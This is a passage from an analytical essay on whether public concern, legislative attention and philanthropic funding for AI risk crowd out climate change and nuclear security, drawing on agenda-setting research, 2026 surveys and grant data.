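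P is the first issue's share in the previous week, and M is its coverage. Q and N are the rival issue's share and coverage. Coverage of the first issue wins over people who were concerned about the rival (M × Q), and coverage of the rival wins over people who were concerned about the first (N × P). b and c measure the strength of these two effects, and both should be positive if attention is zero-sum.

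Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and 16 polls from June 1990 to April 1991. The deficit and the war competed as predicted. War coverage drew public attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, deficit coverage drew it back when the federal government shut down in October, and the war gained again as American troops gathered in the Gulf. The recession didn't fit the model, because news about the war and the deficit made more people name it. This was probably because reporters kept speculating about what both would do to the economy.

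Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The polling method also makes a finding of competition more likely, because someone who names the war as the most important problem usually can't name the deficit as well. A gain for one therefore tends to be a loss for the other, even if nobody has lost interest in either.

The same caution applies to *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), which found mostly competition among issues in Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020. More usefully, it found that issues of economic and physical security were more likely to compete with one another, while issues of quality of life and self-expression, which political scientists call postmaterialist, were more likely to rise together. The environment is the standard postmaterialist example.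 AI could belong to either group, depending on whether people see it as a threat to their jobs or to their privacy.

Two studies by Monika Djerf-Pierre, a Swedish media researcher, show a similar division in television news. In one, covering 30 years of Swedish television, she found that economic news and news of armed conflict crowded out environmental news in times of crisis. In the other, of the main public service news programme from 1961 to 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental problem went with more coverage of the others. Similarly, Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type, on a different continent, in the previous three days.

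British television bulletins seem to fit the first of Djerf-Pierre's findings. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* describes research by Richard Thomas, who compared the BBC's and ITV's late-evening news in 2007 and 2014. By 2014, economic news had increased significantly and environmental news had almost disappeared. But the research compares only two years, and press interest in climate change was unusually high around 2007, so Downs's cycle could explain part of the fall in environmental news regardless of the economy.

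If news coverage of AI follows the same pattern as coverage of the environment, wars and recessions will displace it more than climate change will. Coverage of one AI risk might also increase coverage of others, as happened with environmental problems.

### Many committees and one floor

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the best-known account of how legislatures divide their attention. A person can concentrate on only one thing at a time, but an organisation can work on several by delegating. Congress has committees on farming, banking and the armed forces that can all meet on the same morning, which Jones and Baumgartner call parallel processing. But committees can't pass laws alone. A major bill also needs the backing of party leaders and time for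 debate and votes in the full chamber, and at that level Congress deals with one subject after another.

Policy usually changes only a little from year to year while an issue stays with its committee and the agencies and interest groups around it. The problem may be growing, but legislative leaders aren't watching. When something finally brings it to their attention, they face years of neglected evidence at once and may make a very large change. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in US federal budgets, where tiny and enormous annual changes were more common than a bell curve would predict and moderate changes were less common. They called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

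If they are right, climate change and AI should hardly compete at the committee stage. Members and staff can hold hearings and draft bills on both in the same month. The exception is when one committee handles both subjects, as the Energy and Commerce Committee does for much of the work on each in the US House of Representatives.

Competition should be much harder when a bill is ready for the floor. Members of Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year term and pass a few hundred, many of them minor. A major AI law would need one of the few openings for large bills, and a war, a budget dispute or a climate bill could take it. If policy moves in bursts rather than yearly steps, supporters who miss one may wait a decade for the next, instead of about a year. Kingdon made a similar point about policy windows.

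Leaders can also combine several subjects in one bill. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and would have cut tax credits for clean energy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI clause, but the final law still cut the credits. Neither subject had to wait for its own bill, because the drafters had attached both to one that the leadership was determined to pass. Combining subjects saves floor time, but members may vote on a hazard after very little debate about it.

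### Did talk of extinction displace other work on AI?

The loudest dispute about displacement has been between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about a future AI catastrophe. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes this and the editorial's further claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that present harms stood to lose, among other things, the attention of legislators.

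Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and that limited time and money are a reason to handle them together. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence of what legislators did. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no large distraction effect in individual readers, but that doesn't show what happens in a legislature, where a committee chair has to choose a subject for each hearing even when worried about several.

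Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained in 2023 that people on both sides were asserting whether warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms without looking at any evidence. Grunewald then examined some. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights during the same months. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.

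At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction, and only one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker evidence than the executive order, because it makes sense for an international summit to concentrate on risks that are global by nature. The organisers had reasoned similarly, saying that existing international and national processes were best placed to deal with present harms.

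Grunewald also tested whether Google searches about extinction reduced searches about present harms, after allowing for general interest in AI, which would increase both. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. Grunewald acknowledged that something else probably influenced both kinds of search, which would make these estimates unreliable.

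Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss some of this evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which analyzes the critics' argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of extinction has four effects that distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

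| Alleged effect of talk about extinction | Main replies from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Executives were already powerful, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
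| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and it would risk bringing on more regulation |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about ChatGPT is the most convincing, because a popular new product could easily have increased investment, fear of extinction and the influence of technology executives all at once.

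The reply about politicians is weaker. Legislators had already spent hearings, staff time and votes on the bill on catastrophic risk by the time Newsom vetoed it, so the veto doesn't show that the debate took nothing from other bills. The examples are also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models that September. Both decisions show that a few well-chosen cases can establish little about what politicians concentrate on, though neither is evidence of displacement.

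Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accepted that there could be some tradeoffs. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Their paper shouldn't count as separate evidence, since it cites Grunewald for the trends in searches and funding. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

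Nearly all of this evidence shows how much work on present harms was being done. The critics would have had a strong case if bills on bias had stopped or grants to groups like Buolamwini's had ended. Neither happened, which rules out a collapse in that work during 2023 but not a smaller loss. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing fast after ChatGPT, and work on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. It might also have grown more slowly, if the warnings got some legislators interested in AI in the first place.

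Eisensee and Strömberg's method could help test whether warnings of extinction from AI displace legislative work on present harms. Some warnings come out on quiet news days and get heavy coverage, while others coincide with a war or an election and get very little. If the warnings displace that work, legislators should hold fewer hearings on bias and privacy after heavily covered warnings than after the others. Prominent warnings are rare, though, so the estimate would be rough.

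### Counting AI and climate change in legislatures

The available counts of legislative activity are of little use for judging whether AI has been gaining attention while climate change loses it. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that legislators in all 50 US states introduced AI bills in 2025, and that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023. Neither count includes climate change, and there appears to be no published count for 2025 or 2026 that uses the same method for both subjects in the same legislature.

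Comparing one organisation's count of AI bills with another's count of climate bills would be misleading. One may include every bill that mentions its subject, even in passing, and the other only bills that are mainly about it. A bill on data centres' electricity use could appear in both counts.

The Policy Agendas Project is the natural source for a fair comparison. Baumgartner and Jones founded it to sort decades of US hearings, bills and laws into a consistent set of topics. Its main topics include the environment, energy and technology, but not AI, so researchers would have to pick out the AI items themselves. The present Congress sits until January 2027, so its totals could still change.

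A good count would separate the stages of legislation, because Jones and Baumgartner's account predicts little competition in committee and a lot on the floor. Introducing a bill takes a legislator almost no effort, so the spread of AI bills to all 50 states is weak evidence about competition. The roughly 100 measures that passed are better evidence, because they show that AI can get floor time, at least in state legislatures. Finding out whether they took that time from climate bills would require checking the calendars of 38 legislatures for the bills that were waiting behind them.

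## Has concern about AI overtaken concern about climate change?

Several surveys in 2026 put AI and climate change on the same list, allowing a comparison that legislative records don't. AI ranked above climate change in some and below it in others. In the best-known survey, experts and the public disagreed.

### What the 2026 surveys found

The French insurer AXA published that survey, the *Future Risks Report* (2026), on 13 October 2026. It covers 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Between 14 May and 24 June, the polling company Ipsos asked them to rank five risks out of 20 by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. The experts put AI and big data first and climate change second, while the public put them in the reverse order.

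| AXA edition | AI, experts | AI, public | Climate change, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14th | 19th | 1st |
| 2023 | 4th | 11th | 1st |
| 2025 | 4th | 7th | 1st |
| 2026 | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |

Climate change had topped the experts' list of risks for five years in a row, according to AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026) adds that it had lost first place only once before, to pandemics in 2020. AI made its biggest jump among experts in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, then stayed in fourth place for three years. The public was slower to move AI up its list, and AXA (2023) noted that AI alarmed experts more than everyone else.

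L'ADN reports that 89% of the "experts" on this panel work for AXA and the rest come from its professional networks. They assess risks for a living, but few are likely to study AI or the climate, so the label is generous. Their rankings also vary by region, and those in Europe put geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third.

Respondents who chose AI were mostly worried about harms other than extinction. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that 34% of both the experts and the public who chose AI pointed to human rights, bias and misuse of data. Jobs came next, with 28% of the experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. AXA's result is therefore evidence of concern about AI in general, much of it about the present harms that critics of the extinction statement wanted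 people to notice.

Businesses have also moved AI up their lists of risks. In the 2026 Risk Barometer from Allianz, another insurer, 32% of respondents named AI as a leading risk, which raised it from tenth place the year before to second, behind cyber incidents at 42%. But IT-Online's *Cyber still the top business risk as AI closes the gap* (2026) reports that almost half of the respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the reverse. A company can rank AI high because it is buying a lot of it and worries about being sued.

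Rankings also depend on how far ahead people look. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts judged risks in 2026, over the two years to 2028 and over the ten years to 2036. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Extreme weather ranked higher in both cases, at fourth and first. AXA asked its experts about a period of five to ten years, which is closer to the ten-year period for which the Forum's experts also ranked AI high.

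The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 members of the general public in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers, but GZERO doesn't list climate change among the concerns it overtook. People in rich countries were generally the most pessimistic about AI, while those in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful.

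The claim that Americans now fear AI more than climate change comes from a Chapman University survey of 1,221 US adults in April 2026. Each year Chapman asks people how much they fear each item on a long list, then ranks the items by the share who are afraid or very afraid. AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, both well above climate change. But fear of AI replacing people at work came just below climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. So whether AI has overtaken climate change in this survey depends on which AI fear one picks.

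### How a rank can fall while concern does not

Survey rankings can be a poor guide to how common a fear is. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), fear of AI replacing people at work ranked 17th, at 49.2% of Americans, and fear of climate change ranked 18th, at 48.8%. The difference was about four people in a sample of 1,015. A year later, 49.7% feared that AI would hurt the economy. That share was almost the same, but it ranked seventh, mainly because other fears had declined. Fear of corrupt officials, first in both years, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9% to 51.8%. The 2026 figures come from a Popular Science article, which notes that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, leaves the order from third to tenth place uncertain.

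The list had also changed. In 2025 it had only one item about AI. The items on politics and the economy were new in 2026, and both ranked above climate change. Adding them would have pushed climate change from 18th to 20th even if respondents' views had not changed.

AXA's method makes displacement even more likely. Each person can choose only five risks, so anyone who adds AI has to drop something else, even if it worries them as much as before. When AXA presented the results, Brice Teinturier of Ipsos likewise said that second place did not mean people had stopped worrying about the climate. AXA also revised the panel and the list of risks in 2026. The previous edition listed 25 risks, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). If a shorter list merges two similar risks, people who would have chosen either one now choose the same item, which can rise in the ranking without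 anyone new choosing it. L'ADN therefore advises caution about all changes in rank since 2025.

The Spanish public ranked AI only eighth among risks, even though 75% said they felt vulnerable to it, compared with 67% worldwide, according to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026). However, L'ADN gives the equivalent figure for climate change only for people who had chosen climate as a top risk. If the AI figure has the same basis, the 75% describes only a concerned minority of Spaniards.

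Climate change previously lost first place among AXA's experts in 2020, to the pandemic, but regained it the following year and kept it until 2026. British surveys from spring 2020 found hardly any fall in how serious people considered climate change. The experts had ranked a new emergency above an old problem, and they may have done no more than that with AI. Unlike the pandemic, though, AI is unlikely to recede in a year or two.

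### Did AI take anything from climate change?

Concern about climate change has fallen a little since its high point in 2021, but most of the fall came too early for AI to be the cause. In the surveys that Yale and George Mason universities repeat in the United States, about 70% of adults were at least somewhat worried about global warming in September 2021. The figure had dropped to about 64% by the following spring, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it stayed close to that level through 2025. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), the share of Americans afraid of climate change affecting where they live rose from 38.4% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025, during the AI boom. That rise is within the margin of error, but the surveys show no collapse in concern.

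News coverage of climate change has declined much more clearly than worry about it. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder counts climate stories in newspapers, radio and television around the world. Its global count peaked in 2021, the year of the Glasgow climate summit, and was well below that by 2025. As during the pandemic, this pattern fits the idea of a finite pool of attention better than the idea of a finite pool of worry.

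AI could have taken some of that news space after 2022, because front pages and technology reporters are limited. But the decline had already begun by then, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 more likely started it, since wars also displaced environmental news in Djerf-Pierre's Swedish study. A summit year is also an unusually high starting point, and Downs would have expected interest to decline after it.

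The World Economic Forum's ranking of risks over the next two years is stronger evidence that AI isn't the main cause. Extreme weather fell from second place in the 2025 report to fourth in the 2026 report, while economic confrontation between states rose to first. AI ranked 30th, so it can't have pushed extreme weather down the list.

In 2026 there was also a new war, between the United States and Iran, which raised energy prices. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the conflict, to 74% by early October. AXA's experts, surveyed during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, moved energy risks up to fifth and biodiversity loss down to tenth, its lowest rank ever. AXA warned that the war, energy prices, disease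 outbreaks and European heatwaves may have influenced the answers. The heatwaves would have raised climate change's ranking, and Ipsos finished its interviews before the fires and droughts of July and August, so the same survey in September might have ranked a different risk first.

Party loyalty further complicates American trends, because what people consider a problem depends partly on who is president. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that in May 2024, under President Biden, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats called inflation a very big problem. In April 2026, under President Trump, 55% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The national figure barely moved, from 62% to 66%. Views of climate change may have shifted in a similar way. Democrats, who make up most of the Americans alarmed about it, now have more to complain about, so they could rank it lower without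 caring about it less.

The rise in concern about AI and the decline in concern about climate change were mostly separate. Concern about AI rose quickly from a low level, whereas concern about climate change dropped slightly before that rise began and then levelled off. This evidence doesn't rule out some effect of AI on concern about climate change.

### Afraid of AI, but not voting on it

Far more people say they are afraid of AI than consider it the country's main problem, and far fewer still change their vote because of it.

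Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 Americans between 28 September and 4 October 2026, and half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but far more were very concerned about food (73%), healthcare (69%) and energy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

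Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that between April and October 2026, about 1% named computers or technology and about 1% named the environment or climate change, while 26% named the government, 17% inflation and 7% fuel prices. On this measure, AI hasn't overtaken climate change, and both rank near the bottom.

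The 1% is probably a little too low for AI. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take her job may answer "unemployment", and a problem that is everyone's fourth choice can score zero. But the gap between half and 1% is too large for quirks of coding to explain. The gap is just as wide for terrorism, which suggests that people can keep fearing something for decades after it has stopped mattering much in politics. In spring 2025 half of Americans told Chapman that they were afraid of a terrorist attack, but by August 2026 fewer than 1% named terrorism as the top problem. The share was 46% just after the attacks of September 2001, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026).

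The pattern extends beyond the United States. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), people in 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing problem. Public First's question made it easier to name AI as a concern because it let people give several answers and asked about the next five years instead of today.

Influence on voting is an even harder test of concern. In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. Half called the economy extremely important, half said so of healthcare, and 47% said so of the war in Iran. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that climate change came last, at 29%. Its summary of the poll doesn't mention AI. The 29% is much higher than the 1% who name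 the environment as the top problem, because voters could call every issue extremely important.

A voter who did care most about AI would also have had trouble deciding which party to vote against. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. This both hinders and helps AI governance. Politicians have little to gain from an issue on which neither party has an advantage, but AI has not yet become the kind of partisan dispute that has blocked American climate laws.

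### What the attention produced in the United States

Rising attention to AI since 2023 has led to laws in some states, as would be expected if a lack of attention had been holding AI governance back. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027. One Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

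The federal government has gone no further than a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". By early November Congress appeared to have passed no binding law on the most advanced models.

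By this point, the main obstacle in Washington may have been opposition to binding rules rather than a lack of attention. If so, another year of alarming headlines would not have removed it. The president was clearly aware of the subject. He invited six technology companies to the White House to sign a document about superintelligence. Before that, in December 2025, he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AXA's experts seem to have a similar impression of governments in general. Of those who chose AI as a top risk, 7% considered the authorities well prepared in 2023, 11% in 2025 and 9% in 2026, although the European Union adopted its AI Act during that period.

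The reply is that although officials were aware of AI and the public was worried about it, a senator who voted against an AI law in 2026 had little reason to fear losing her seat over it. When 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. With AI at 1%, legislators faced much less pressure. Industry and the White House can also sustain their opposition more easily when voters aren't paying attention, so the two explanations overlap.

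The state laws count against the strongest version of this reply. Nothing suggests that AI decides many more votes in California or New York than it does nationally, yet both states passed laws on it. In August 2022, Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, though only a few per cent of the public named the environment as the top problem. So low salience doesn't prevent a law if the party in power wants one. Democrats controlled Congress in 2022, as they did the legislatures and governors' offices of California and New York when those states passed their AI laws.

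Salience may matter more for whether a law lasts. Congress cut the clean energy credits in that climate law three years later, while most voters were focused on other issues. An AI law passed because of expert alarm and a friendly majority would face the same risk. To protect it, many voters would have to care enough about AI to punish politicians for repealing it, and in 2026 the main issues competing for those voters' attention were prices, healthcare and a war, not climate change.

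## Does money for one hazard come out of another's budget?

Private donors don't need votes, so they can pay for work on a hazard that few voters think about. Charities, universities and think tanks that work on AI governance rely on these donors, as do groups that work on nuclear policy and climate change. Grants leave a record, which makes competition for money easier to check than competition for attention. But the records are incomplete, and AI companies and their founders have not yet given away the largest sums they promised in 2026.

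### Climate and AI funding have both grown

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that donors gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate change mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) in 2024, about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide. Foundations gave $6 billion of this, 30% more than in 2023 and over twice as much as in 2020 (Menon and Dooley, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, 2026). Individuals gave the rest, but their gifts are much harder to trace, and there is no comparable evidence that they have doubled.

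Funding for AI safety is much smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a grant-making platform's continually updated digest, lists 13 funders whose grants totaled about $570 million in 2025. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. The bulletin has no total for 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025, but giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, fell somewhat.

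Both totals are rough, and they count some money twice because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also makes grants to smaller funders on the list. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, but that $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only AI.

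By the autumn, its public database showed only about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. The database leaves out some large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. Adding that grant brings the figure to about $447 million, already more than the $409 million recorded for all of 2025. So AI funding grew in 2026, but perhaps not threefold. The bulletin also doesn't separate AI governance from technical research, so the amount for governance alone is unknown, though it must be much smaller.

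| Cause | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation (foundations only) | Under $3 billion in 2020 | $6 billion in 2024 |
| AI safety and governance | About $570 million in 2025 | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| Nuclear issues | $83.7 million in 2018 | $27.2 million in 2021 |

Climate and AI funding both grew, so neither grew by shrinking the other's budget. But climate funding might have grown faster without AI. The two series also barely overlap, because the climate figures stop in 2024, before most of the recorded growth in AI funding. Menon says, however, that early signs suggest climate giving held steady or rose in 2025.

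The amounts of money involved are better evidence here than whether funding rose or fell. If every dollar that went to AI safety in 2025 had come from climate foundations, they would have lost less than a tenth of what they gave in 2024. Their giving actually rose by about $1.4 billion that year, more than twice the AI total for 2025. The same calculation for 2026 gives almost a third, so AI funding is now large enough to noticeably reduce climate funding if it comes from the same donors. A shift among individual donors would be impossible to detect, because the low and high estimates of climate giving are $6.7 billion apart, about 12 times the AI total for 2025.

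AI and climate funding seem to come mostly from different donors, however. Coefficient alone supplied over 70% of the AI total in 2025. It divides its money among about a dozen causes, the best known of which are global health and animal welfare. If Moskovitz and Tuna, its main funders, had never taken an interest in AI, more of their money would probably have gone to those two causes than to climate.

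### Did AI take money from nuclear security?

Nuclear security looks like a case where a hazard lost money as AI gained it. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists grants from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database that two associations of funders and researchers maintain:

| Year | Grants for nuclear issues |
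|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The withdrawal of the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders in the field, seems to explain only a small part of the fall, although it is the usual explanation. Nearly nine tenths of the fall had happened by 2020, and MacArthur only announced its decision at the end of that year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used the same database to put MacArthur's average at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020. The foundation then committed $30 million in final grants for 2021 to 2023, or about $10 million a year. A cut of $5 million a year would explain less than a tenth of the drop since 2018.

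MacArthur may not have cut its nuclear grants at all in 2021. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* put the foundation's share of that year's nuclear grants at nearly 60%, which would be about $16 million.

Starting from 2018 also exaggerates the decline, because funding was exceptionally high that year. Toma gives an average of $47 million a year for the whole field between 2014 and 2020. Compared with that average, funding had fallen by about 40% by 2021, rather than two thirds, which is still a serious loss for a small field. Large multi-year grants can cause peaks like the one in 2018 if a database counts them in the year of the award. The latest figures may also be too low, since the forecasting question dates from about 2022 and funders often report their grants late.

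MacArthur's stated reason for leaving was that its goal looked out of reach, which had nothing to do with AI. In 2015 it had made nuclear weapons one of four "big bets", its time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals. The aim was to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that an outside evaluation in 2020 found the groups it funded had a significant effect on nuclear risk. But the evaluators saw no clear path to a stable nuclear regime by 2025 or an agreement on weapons material by 2030. President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 had made such an agreement much less likely.

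Some people in the field doubted that MacArthur had given its real reason for leaving. In a comment on Todd's *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, one reader argued that the evaluation covered only the strategy on weapons material, and that internal politics and changing priorities had led MacArthur to leave the field altogether. Even so, the new priorities are unlikely to have been AI or climate change. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reports that the foundation was winding down all four of its big bets, including the nuclear one and one on climate change. The nuclear field suffered most because it had so few other funders.

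Foundations were leaving international security long before donors gave much thought to AI. The number making grants in the field fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994 (Persbo and Seyle, 2025, *Reclaiming Relevance*). The Cold War had ended, and the remaining programmes turned increasingly to terrorism and civil wars. Those newer subjects may have crowded out nuclear weapons, or donors may have believed that the danger had passed. Either explanation fits Downs's cycle, in which interest in a problem fades well before anyone has solved it.

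AI may have done more to keep other donors from replacing the money. Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after MacArthur left, because Longview planned to give around $10 million. Todd, who writes about effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they will do the most good, says the $10 million was to come from the Future Fund. This was the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in a fraud in 2022. He says Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, didn't step in. It had become more selective and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity, which covers the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. Longview's nuclear programme had about $500,000 to give in 2023.

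A fraud removed the replacement money, and then a donor with other priorities declined to restore it. If Open Philanthropy would have funded nuclear policy had AI seemed less urgent, this was crowding out. But the donor could have afforded to fund both. Todd thought that $3 million a year would let Longview pick up the best projects MacArthur had dropped, and Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants in 2025 were more than 130 times that. Coefficient presumably thought the next $3 million would do more good elsewhere. Todd wanted someone to fill the gap but wasn't sure that Coefficient was wrong.

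No comparable total exists for nuclear funding after 2021, but some donors have returned. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded nuclear work since the 1980s, set up a two-year, $10.2 million consortium with Longview Philanthropy and others. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that its first round awarded $5.4 million and that promising proposals had asked for more than $68 million. Carnegie also gave $8.2 million to 20 organisations in January 2026, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). These sums don't bring nuclear funding back to its level in the 2010s.

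AI also brings some money into the nuclear field. Longview's fund gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear command and the risk of escalation, so groups that study warning systems have a new reason to apply for grants. Climate change has also brought in money. The MacArthur Foundation put $2.2 million of its final grants into work on the security risks of building more nuclear power stations to cut emissions, according to its *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*. Such funding helps some nuclear experts more than others, since a specialist in verifying warhead numbers may have little to say about AI.

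### When one donor funds several hazards

Competition is most direct when one donor divides a fixed sum among several catastrophic risks, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. In an unofficial count of its 2025 grants, which sorted 89 organisations by the work described on their websites, AI received about $29.4 million of $34.2 million (86%). Biosecurity received about $2.6 million (7%), and all other catastrophic risks together, including nuclear war, received about $160,000. Some groups work on more than one hazard, but even the lowest estimate for AI was $28.2 million.

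The person who made the count believed that the fund had once spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk and general preparedness, but hadn't analysed earlier years in the same detail. If that impression is right, money for AI probably displaced money for other work, because the fund's budget hardly grew. By its own totals, it gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025.

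Other donors that once funded work on a range of hazards have narrowed their focus. In August 2026 the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported work on several threats to humanity's future, closed it and opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on administrative friction over certain kinds of grant, so AI wasn't necessarily the cause, but people working on other hazards, such as supervolcanoes, now have one fewer fund to apply to.

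In 2026, growth in funding eased some of this pressure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew to $63 million after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor. If AI's share is 86% again, other causes will receive almost $9 million from that round, up from less than $5 million in 2025. The fund also opened a small, separate round of $2 million to $4 million for climate change.

Coefficient has also been growing in several areas. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which finds effective charities in global health and poverty, to $1 billion, because it expected much more money for such work in the future. BlueDot Impact, which began as an AI safety training organisation, now also makes grants in biosecurity. In November 2026 all ten projects on its list for would-be founders were in biosecurity. Biosecurity is linked to AI because AI could help someone design a pathogen,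 and the same worry has led the OpenAI Foundation to include biological threats in its AI programme. Climate change has no comparable link to the fears that brought most of these donors to AI.

### How much of the new AI wealth is money?

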